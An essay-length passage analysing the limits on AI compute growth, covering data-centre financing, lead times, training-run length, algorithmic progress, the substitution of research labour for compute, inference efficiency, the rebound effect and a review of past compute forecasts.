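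Spending could physically exceed five percent, but financing it gets difficult at about the time it reaches that level. The five companies would have to raise roughly $1 trillion from outside in 2028 alone if their spending and cash flow both continued on trend. Growth of 70 percent a year therefore probably has to slow by 2028, and it can hardly last beyond 2030 unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. There is little sign of that yet. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve estimated that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to American growth in early 2026. But that boost came from building data centres and buying software, and it would disappear if the spending stopped rising.

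Analysts expect spending growth to slow even sooner, with spending almost flat after 2027, but their forecasts have a poor record. Murugaboopathy and Dogra (2026), in *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure*, report that the average forecast for 2026 spending rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. The companies say they will spend significantly more in 2027.

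Even with flat spending, the computing power sold each year would grow by about 30 percent, because AI chips deliver about that much more computing per dollar each year. If the computing power sold had been growing 2.5-fold a year until then, installed computing power would increase by 78 percent in the first year of flat spending, 57 percent in the second and 47 percent in the third, ignoring chips that wear out.

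### Is finance already the bottleneck?

Amazon and Microsoft can borrow easily, so a young company that needs far more compute than it can afford is a better test of whether financing limits compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Outside investors have since committed to lend nearly the whole amount.

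About $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for this one deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if the payments stop. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. They fall into three groups:

| Debt | Amount | Interest | If Anthropic stops paying |
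|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Repaid early, with Broadcom's support |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid early, with Broadcom's support |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, without support |

As the supplier, Broadcom must cover most of any loss on A1 and A2, up to a reported $29 billion. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites with 1.43 GW of capacity. The data-centre operator Fluidstack rents them on Anthropic's behalf, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

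Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and the interest rates support this. If the A2 lenders had charged the same 8.5 percent as the unsupported group, Anthropic would pay an extra $660 million a year, or 1.4 percent of its yearly revenue of $47 billion as of May 2026.

The weaker point is that most of the money depended on a supplier's promise. Only 13 percent of the TPU debt relies on Anthropic and the equipment alone, and nobody knows whether investors would have lent the other $30 billion on those terms at any interest rate. Broadcom and Google can make such promises for several more deals, but not without limit, and closing the trillion-dollar gap of 2028 would take about 20 packages of this size in one year. Their promises are also least reliable when lenders would need them most, because a slump in AI that bankrupted Anthropic would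 hurt its suppliers too.

A sponsored article in The Information argues the opposite under the headline "Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck". It combines an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of up to $50 billion per gigawatt with a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of data-centre demand by 2030, and arrives at a total of almost $7 trillion. That is a good reason to expect trouble raising capital later in the decade, but the executives quoted in the article give little support to the claim that capital is the bottleneck today. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, says that money is always available to fulfil contracts with creditworthy customers. Charles Fisher of Lambda, a competitor, calls the difficulty "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because customers want capacity sooner than anyone can build it.

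Microsoft's experience fits Fisher's description, in that the company had the money but not the buildings. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity.

Some of the capital also seems to come from other parts of the economy. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, finds that American business investment outside technology fell year on year for six consecutive quarters, up to early 2026. Knightley thinks AI spending displaced this investment, although interest rates and trade policy may also have discouraged it.

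### Growth by taking a larger share

A developer can also grow by outbidding other users for compute. At the end of 2025, Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million H100-equivalents and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI had 1.7 million, so the three companies together had roughly 3.4 million of the 12 to 16 million in operation, or 21 to 28 percent. Epoch AI gives a range of 20 to 30 percent.

How long AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world total grows depends on the two growth rates, which have to be measured in the same unit. In 2025, the world's computing power tripled, measured in H100-equivalents. OpenAI's reported capacity in gigawatts also tripled, from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. Because its newer chips did more computing per watt, its computing power roughly quadrupled and its share of the world total rose by about a third. Comparing OpenAI's growth in gigawatts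 with the world's growth in H100-equivalents would miss that increase.

If the three developers together start with 25 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their share after *t* years is

25% × (4/3)ᵗ

Their share reaches half of the world's compute after 2.4 years, in spring 2028, and all of it after 4.8 years. If the world's stock instead grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, they have half by August 2027 and all of it by early 2029. In practice they would have to slow down well before then, since Google, Meta and Chinese companies will not give up all their chips.

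OpenAI's plans are consistent with this growth continuing for a few more years. It expects capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power about 3.5-fold if chips continue to do 40 percent more computation per watt each year. It also planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

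Competition for existing chips has already raised their price. The hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved compute from xAI to Anthropic, so the combined share held by the three developers did not change.

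Developers can also give training a larger share of their compute. Epoch AI calculates that this could keep training runs growing fivefold for a year or two after growth in their total compute slows.

Once both kinds of reallocation run out, frontier developers can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the world's output of compute also quadruples each year. With chip performance per dollar improving 30 percent a year, annual spending would have to triple each year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029. More likely, frontier developers will slow to the industry's pace around the end of the decade.

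### Does each tenfold increase take longer?

Even with enough money, larger projects take more time. Epoch AI's researchers argue that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time:

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | 0.5 |
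| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 |

OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute when the paper was written, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a single developer would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

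An extra year for each tenfold increase seems too little to cause a five-year delay, because $15 billion to $1 trillion is only 1.8 tenfold increases. The rest comes from the assumption that investors wait for the results of one round before they pay for the next. A simple model reproduces the figure. Suppose spending multiplies by the same factor in every round, and each round takes longer than the last. Then

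total delay = T × a × x² / (2L)

where T is the time a tenfold increase takes at today's pace (2.9 years), a is the lead time added by each tenfold increase, x is the number of tenfold increases, and L is the length of a round today. If a and L are both one year, the delay is 4.9 years. Growth in this model slows gradually, from 2.2-fold a year to 1.3-fold at a trillion dollars, and never reaches a ceiling.

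The result depends heavily on *a*, the time added by each tenfold increase. The researchers also consider a value of only four months, which gives a delay of 1.6 years. They admit there is little evidence on how much faster a company could build by paying more.

Recent projects have been faster than the table suggests. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, and the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, even though some cost more than $30 billion. The researchers expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's list of planned sites now shows it setting a record in January 2028. OpenAI's spending growth has also increased, from about 2.2-fold a year to threefold.

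The assumption about waiting is even more questionable. A long lead time by itself only requires companies to order earlier. If a company orders in 2026 what it expects to need in 2029, and does the same every year, its compute can grow as fast as before. The companies are doing this on a huge scale. At the end of September, Google had promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. It had also committed $152 billion to leases that had not begun and similar obligations. Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas and Louisiana from 2028 and 2029. Investors who lend before seeing the results remove the delay that the argument depends on, but they risk being wrong about demand several years ahead.

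Ordering early does not help if there are too few people to do the work. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, warns that a shortage of skilled workers could slow construction despite billions in funding. Higher wages can attract electricians from other projects, and some may be available, since Knightley finds that other non-residential construction has stopped growing. But training more electricians takes years. As with memory, supply can be reallocated quickly at the expense of other users, but the total grows slowly. The shortage could also explain some of the late deliveries, though Microsoft did not give that reason.

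### How long a training run can last

Developers who cannot get more chips can train for longer on the ones they have. The practical limit of about nine months follows from the speed of progress. Suppose a model has to be ready by a certain date, and its developer is stuck with the chips and methods available when training starts. For a run of T years, the useful compute is proportional to

T × e^(−hT)

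where h is the rate at which chips and methods together improve. This is largest when T = 1/h.

If each year chips give 30 percent more computing per dollar and better methods cut the compute needed to a third, the combined improvement is 3.9-fold, so h is 1.36 and the best run length is 8.8 months. If only the chips improved, the best length would be almost four years. The formula is too strict, because developers can replace some chips and change some methods during a run, but it explains why the limit is months rather than years.

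It also means that the limit on run length is not fixed. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, the best length for a run would rise to 18 months. A slowdown elsewhere would therefore make longer runs worthwhile, and time would partly replace chips, as Solow would expect. A run twice as long uses twice the compute on the same hardware, and the latency limit on its size is 2.8 times as high. But this is a one-time doubling, equal to only about six and a half months of growth at 3.6-fold a year.

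### Building for demand that does not come

Delays cause overshoot in World3, and they could do the same to AI companies, which order capacity years before they know the demand.

Suppose they order enough for demand to grow 70 percent a year over the two years it takes to build. Capacity then rises 2.9-fold. If demand grows more slowly and they stop ordering until it catches up, the results are:

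| Actual growth in demand, per year | Capacity as a multiple of demand after two years | Further years until demand catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 0% | 2.9 | Never |

A modest error would give the industry a few bad quarters. But if growth were 20 percent, which would still be very good for most industries, chip orders would stop for almost four years, and the factories that had expanded to meet them would sit idle.

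Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* compares the spending to a leveraged buyout, in which investors borrow heavily to acquire a business and count on its earnings to repay the debt. The bet fails if the business earns too little or too late, or if borrowing becomes more expensive. Dubach also asks what would happen if the cost of running models fell 100-fold before the equipment was paid for. About 65 percent of Alphabet's infrastructure spending goes to servers and networking equipment, which it writes off over six years. If the same holds across the industry, the equipment bought in 2026 alone will add about $84 billion a year to companies' costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $72 billion in the first half of 2026.

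So far, however, demand has exceeded supply. Cheaper models have not made older chips worthless, and the price of renting a chip has risen. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue was 103 percent higher than a year earlier. Microsoft has contracts for $677 billion of revenue that it has not yet recorded. These contracts are less reassuring if many of them are with AI developers, which mostly rent their compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and can pay only if their own customers keep spending more. In that case, lower demand than expected would affect the developers, their cloud providers and their lenders together.

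On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors had started to worry about AI spending and partly because Intel issued a poor forecast. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if the technology companies sneeze, "the rest of the market would catch pneumonia". Growth that relies on outside money can stop abruptly when investors lose confidence, which would look more like *The Limits to Growth* than like the gradual slowdown that analysts forecast.

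A crash in spending would not immediately reduce installed compute. At New Carlisle, electricity makes up less than a tenth of the cost, so once the site is built, the price of compute could fall by about 90 percent before the owner saved money by switching the site off. Bankruptcy would transfer the chips to new owners, who could rent them out cheaply.

The fleet would also be young, with most of its computing power in chips less than two years old. If the chips last six years and nobody buys more, most of that computing power would remain for another four years and then disappear over the next two. With demand growing 20 percent a year, buyers would return just before the decline began, and installed compute would level off instead of collapsing. The total would fall only if demand stayed weak for longer than the chips last.

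## Algorithms and research labour as substitutes for compute

A developer who cannot get more chips can look for algorithms that reach the same performance with fewer operations. A better algorithm needs no factory or grid connection, but researchers have to find it first, and their experiments use a lot of compute. Algorithms are therefore a good substitute for compute only if the savings do not depend on ever larger training runs and researchers can make progress without running ever more experiments.

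### How much compute an algorithm saves

Suppose an old training method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, and a new method needs C/f. Researchers call f the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 3 means the new method needs a third of the compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed hundreds of published models and estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. The method resembles Solow's in the 1950s, when he measured technical progress as the part of economic growth that capital and labour could not explain. Such an estimate does not identify the inventions responsible.

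In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the sources of algorithmic progress. They took a small modern language model, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the individual gains together gives 21.7, but because the gains overlapped, the modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design. Published estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, bring the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

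### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor by training models of different sizes. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer improved compute efficiency 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher level that took more compute to reach.

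If a model's avoidable error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ with the old method and C⁻ᵇ with the new one, then

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

When the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. When b is larger, the gain keeps growing with compute. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023, the results are:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms | Grows with scale? |
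|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% | Yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | 12% | No |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% | |

The second row refers to a 2022 correction to the advice that developers should spend extra compute mainly on larger models. Researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion.

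Some apparent algorithmic progress is therefore growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. The developer's efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63 percent a year without any new algorithms, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

The 63 percent depends on compute growing 4.1-fold a year, which implies that the gain is proportional to compute to the power of 0.35. If compute grew only 1.3-fold a year, roughly what better chips would provide with flat spending, the gain would rise 10 percent a year, and with constant compute it would not rise at all. These algorithms are complements of compute, so a shortage of chips would slow measured algorithmic progress too.

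How much of all progress is like this remains uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation, and a small error in an exponent changes the total a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also tested for changes in the exponents and judged them negligible. But in historical data larger models tend to be newer, which makes it hard to separate the effect of scale from that of invention. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a straight line,

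capability = k × log(compute) + b

and assumes that better algorithms raise b, which saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. It concedes that they might raise k instead, in which case the savings would depend on scale.

The experiments also leave out inventions since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. Those models need much more compute for every answer, so inference uses up part of the compute saved in training.

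### Can researchers replace experiments?

If a company has few chips for experiments, more or better researchers might make up for the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this works. They used the constant-elasticity production function described earlier, with research compute and research labour as the two inputs.

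A company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more of whichever becomes cheaper. With K for research compute, H for the number of staff, w for wages and r for the price of compute, the relationship is

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

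The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. The number of experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier run. By this measure, experiments became more expensive, because the compute used in frontier runs grew faster than its price fell. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

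Data from the same companies and years therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether the scarce input is defined as an operation or a large experiment. Defining it as a large experiment is more plausible for inventions whose benefits appear only at scale than for the many small improvements that work equally well at any size.

The data cannot settle the question. Companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The number of frontier experiments in their data therefore never changes, and training compute appears on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain its suspiciously good fit. The estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade, as they acknowledge, though a constant ratio other than one third would do no harm. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's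 compute in 2024 went to experiments, which does not fit a ratio of one third.

The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. The second version gives more consistent results, between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check, but an elasticity of substitution cannot be negative, so something in the model or the data is wrong. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, which would be much better evidence.

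### If AI supplies the labour

The elasticity matters more if AI can do the work of researchers, because the supply of labour could then grow much faster than the supply of chips. This table shows what happens to research output if labour increases and the compute for experiments stays the same, assuming equal weights on the two inputs:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
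|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No ceiling |
| 0.89 | 2.9× | 7.2× | About 270× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

When the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is below one, the two are complements, and a fixed supply of compute limits the gains from adding labour. How soon that limit matters depends on the elasticity's value. At 0.89 the limit is so high that it would hardly matter for years, while at 0.5 most of the benefit arrives with the first tenfold increase in labour.

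Research can also speed itself up. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. If progress kept accelerating in this way without more chips, it would be a software-only intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu write the rate at which algorithms improve as

dA/dt = θ × Aᵠ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research output as in the table, L is labour and θ is a constant. The exponent φ shows whether past progress makes further progress easier, and λ allows for duplicated work when many researchers work at once. With an elasticity above 1, the explosion happens if φ + λ is greater than 1, which earlier research found possible. With an elasticity below 1, φ alone has to exceed 1, which would mean that progress accelerates without limit even with a fixed number of human researchers. They consider this fairly implausible.

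AI labour also requires compute. Agents run on the same chips as experiments, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to run fewer experiments if it wants more agents, until its algorithms improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for agents, experiments and training as separate possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on labour. It models research as many tasks that complement one another, so making agents cheaper at what they already do helps less and less unless they also learn the tasks that only humans can do. An intelligence explosion is therefore not certain even without compute bottlenecks, which the model deliberately leaves out.

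### Working around scarce compute

The most promising way to work around a shortage of compute is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers could reliably predict the result of a frontier run from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips would give them a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to do this does not affect whether an intelligence explosion occurs. If AI researchers kept getting better at it, however, the number of useful experiments they could run on the same chips would keep growing.

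This is harder because the gains from algorithms depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important invention may look modest in a small test, and that some might even reduce performance. Researchers who run only small experiments would then discard the most important ideas.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought accepts that scale dependence weakens the case for a software-only explosion, but thinks the effect is small. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses the ratio

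r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In many models, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1. Past efficiency growth is too high to use in this formula, because training compute grew at the same time and made new algorithms look better.

Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP the next. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain from better algorithms appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the new algorithms on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

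The correction is small because the company compares models only a year apart. Gundlach and colleagues compared designs across a decade in which compute grew enormously, so a much larger share of their total depended on scale. But even in Davidson's example, the growth rate, which is the logarithm of the gain, falls by about a quarter. That would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9, turning the explosion into a slowdown. How much the reduction matters depends on how far r is from 1, and companies have not published the measurements needed to estimate r.

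The correction also assumes that researchers would have found the same algorithms with less compute. If they need large experiments to recognise a good idea, a fixed supply of chips would reduce the number of discoveries as well as the benefit of each one.

### What the companies report

In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed in 75 percent of those that involved complex inference code.

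If the tasks took equal time and agents completed 46 percent of them instantly, a researcher who still had to do all the others could finish at most 1/0.54, or 1.85, times as much. Agents can also do work that nobody would otherwise have had time for, but the tasks they fail at still delay any project that needs them.

Coding agents use a good deal of compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Epoch AI finds that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. At that pace, spending would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend must end soon, however useful the agents are.

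The most direct evidence of faster progress comes from Anthropic. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a review by the evaluation group METR, which found that the company's overall rate of capability progress had doubled in the year to October 2026. Employees informally reported that internal AI tools had made them about twelve times as productive. O'Shei expects cluster time to replace code as the constraint, because a faster team still has to wait for its experiments.

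Taken at face value, twelve times the labour for twice the progress fits an elasticity of about 0.55, if the number of frontier experiments stayed the same. But people tend to judge their own productivity poorly, and writing code faster does not speed up every part of research. Anthropic's spending on compute is also growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, so some of the extra progress may have come from more compute. METR noted that the public version of the review omitted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

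In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

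In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said that AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's contribution may have changed since DeepMind's October report, since the company released several models that autumn. The report is still better evidence for the period it covers, because it is based on measurements.

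DeepMind's result is consistent with a low elasticity, but also with a high one if agents had added little usable labour by then. If labour has been the constraint, progress should speed up in 2027 as agents learn the tasks they now fail at. If compute for experiments is the constraint, better agents will instead spend more of their time waiting for chips.

### Getting more agents from the same compute

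Improvements in running models depend less on discoveries at frontier scale. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The estimate uses an index, introduced in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that also counts a chip's memory and its communication with other chips. Most of the gain came from newer chips, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

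Software can also use plentiful arithmetic to save scarce memory bandwidth. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. To write each token, the rack must read 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes almost a millisecond. One reading can serve many users at once, so operators group their requests. With short requests, output per rack rises with the number of users up to about 870, after which arithmetic becomes the limit.

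In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Kimi also stores a compressed record of the conversation, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic in one part of the model but greatly reduces the data it has to read. A developer can make such changes without waiting for new chips, though some require a new model.

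From real tests, Epoch AI estimates that these systems achieve about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth. Perfect software could therefore raise output by a factor of at most 3.3 where memory bandwidth is the limit, and 1.5 where arithmetic speed is. Larger gains would have to come from smaller or differently designed models.

Agents need a lot of memory because they keep long conversations open. According to SemiAnalysis, operators have to move part of each conversation's record from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary memory or solid-state drives, and route the conversation to a machine that already holds the relevant part. This is close to the substitution Solow had in mind, in which cheaper materials and cleverer organisation replace an expensive component.

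Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips made over two years could run a workforce of tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models, or billions using cheaper ones. Their estimate uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory.

### The rebound effect and the 2026 compute crunch

Using compute more efficiently does not necessarily reduce the amount people use. When a service becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. Suppose an improvement cuts the compute needed for each task by a factor of g, and the price falls by the same factor. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, total compute use changes by a factor of

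g^(ε − 1)

With a tenfold improvement and an elasticity of 0.5, total use falls by about two thirds. With an elasticity of 1 it stays the same, and with 1.5 it triples.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. Computing per dollar has grown only about 1.3-fold a year, so the remaining reduction, roughly tenfold a year, must have come mainly from better software and from smaller models that match older large ones. If people had kept asking for the same work, the industry would have needed about a tenth as much compute each year as the year before.

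Instead, demand seems to have outgrown supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about tenfold. To judge when demand might overtake supply, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the world's Blackwell chips, about 40 percent of all AI computing power, could have written at the end of 2025:

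| Length of each request, in tokens | Tokens written per second, all Blackwell chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

If every software engineer who used AI daily had used it as intensively as staff at Meta or Apple, they would have wanted between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. At 25,000 tokens per request, a typical length for coding agents, the time until demand catches up with supply is

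ln(capacity / demand) / ln(10 / 3.4)

That is between five months and just over three years from the end of 2025. With the longest requests, the higher demand estimate was already eight times capacity. The calculation is rough, because tokens from small models count the same as tokens from large ones and not every engineer will become a heavy user. But it shows why long agent tasks should run short of compute first.

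There were signs of a shortage by the spring. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Chip rental prices had also risen 30 percent by May, although chips normally lose value as better ones appear. Rationing and rising prices together are stronger evidence of a shortage than token counts, because a company could process more tokens for many reasons but would have little reason to turn paying customers away if it had spare chips.

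It is harder to say how much of the demand is a rebound. A programmer who hands a day's work to an agent in 2026 could not have bought that service in 2023 at any price. Demand would have grown as models became more capable, even if prices had not fallen. The data show that efficiency has not reduced the need for compute, but they do not give the value of ε.

If ε is above one, better algorithms make chips, memory or power run short sooner. In World3, industrial growth similarly cancels each technical remedy. Unlike in World3, AI users get more work from every chip in the meantime, and everyday users can switch to smaller models, which Epoch AI expects to match today's frontier before long. The users with the fewest substitutes would be those who always need the best model, including the AI companies' own researchers.

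## Past forecasts of a compute slowdown and what happened

People have been forecasting how long AI compute can keep growing since at least 2018. Some extended a trend and others looked for the limit that would end it, so their record is a rough test of both Solow's argument and the one in Limits to Growth.

### The trend of 2012 to 2018

In *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI measured the compute used in the largest training runs. It grew 300,000-fold between the image classifier AlexNet (2012) and the Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017), doubling every 3.4 months. They thought this growth could continue for several more years. The largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so they wrote that "absolute limits remain far away".

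At that pace they were only about five years away. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year. If spending grew as fast as compute, the time from $5 million to $1 trillion would be

ln(200,000) / ln(11.5) = 5.0 years

If compute per dollar doubled every two years, it would be 5.8 years.

Growth slowed well before that. A 2021 post on LessWrong, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the largest run had less than doubled in three years, when the trend called for about ten doublings. The trend was therefore at least 500 times too high. Extended to July 2025, it gives about 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 50,000 times what Grok 4 used. Starting from AlphaGo Zero exaggerates the error, because DeepMind's run was unusual in using roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate games as to train the model.

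Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, had called the growth rate "astoundingly fast" within two months of OpenAI's post. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) worked out the consequences in CSET's *AI and Compute* (2022). They extended the same trend and asked when one model would cost as much as the whole output of the United States:

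| Assumed improvement in compute per dollar | Date when one model costs as much as US GDP |
|---|---|
| None | June 2026 |
| Doubles every four years | November 2026 |
| Doubles every two years | May 2027 |

They also estimated that by December 2025 a single model would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would delay this by only one year. As in *The Limits to Growth*, a large error in the supply barely changes the date. They put Nvidia's shipments to data centres at about 28 million chips a year, while later reports put them at 2.64 million in 2022, but an error of that size would change their date by only about a year.

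Lohn and Musser correctly said that the trend could not last and might already have slowed. They were less accurate in expecting progress to depend far more on efficiency than on "massive increases in compute usage", as training compute continued to grow about fivefold a year. They estimated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 chips a year and cost over $2 billion, which they considered affordable for a nation-state. At the chip speed they assumed, this training run would use 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Three years later, xAI, a private company, used slightly more for Grok 4.

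### Four limits on training in 2030

Epoch AI's August 2024 study started from the limits. It asked whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and estimated separately what power, chips, data and latency would allow. For power and chips, the calculation was essentially

largest run = total supply × share available to one run × computing speed per unit × training time

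It assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one developer could get 10 to 40 percent of the supply. Each input was a range, and a simulation drew values from these ranges many times. The simulation linked some of the inputs, so the model included a little substitution. For example, slow improvement in chips tended to go with longer training runs.

Epoch AI based its estimate of power needs on Meta's Llama 3.1, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and used 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to be 4 times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last 3 times as long. Power would then have to grow only about 200-fold, to 6 GW.

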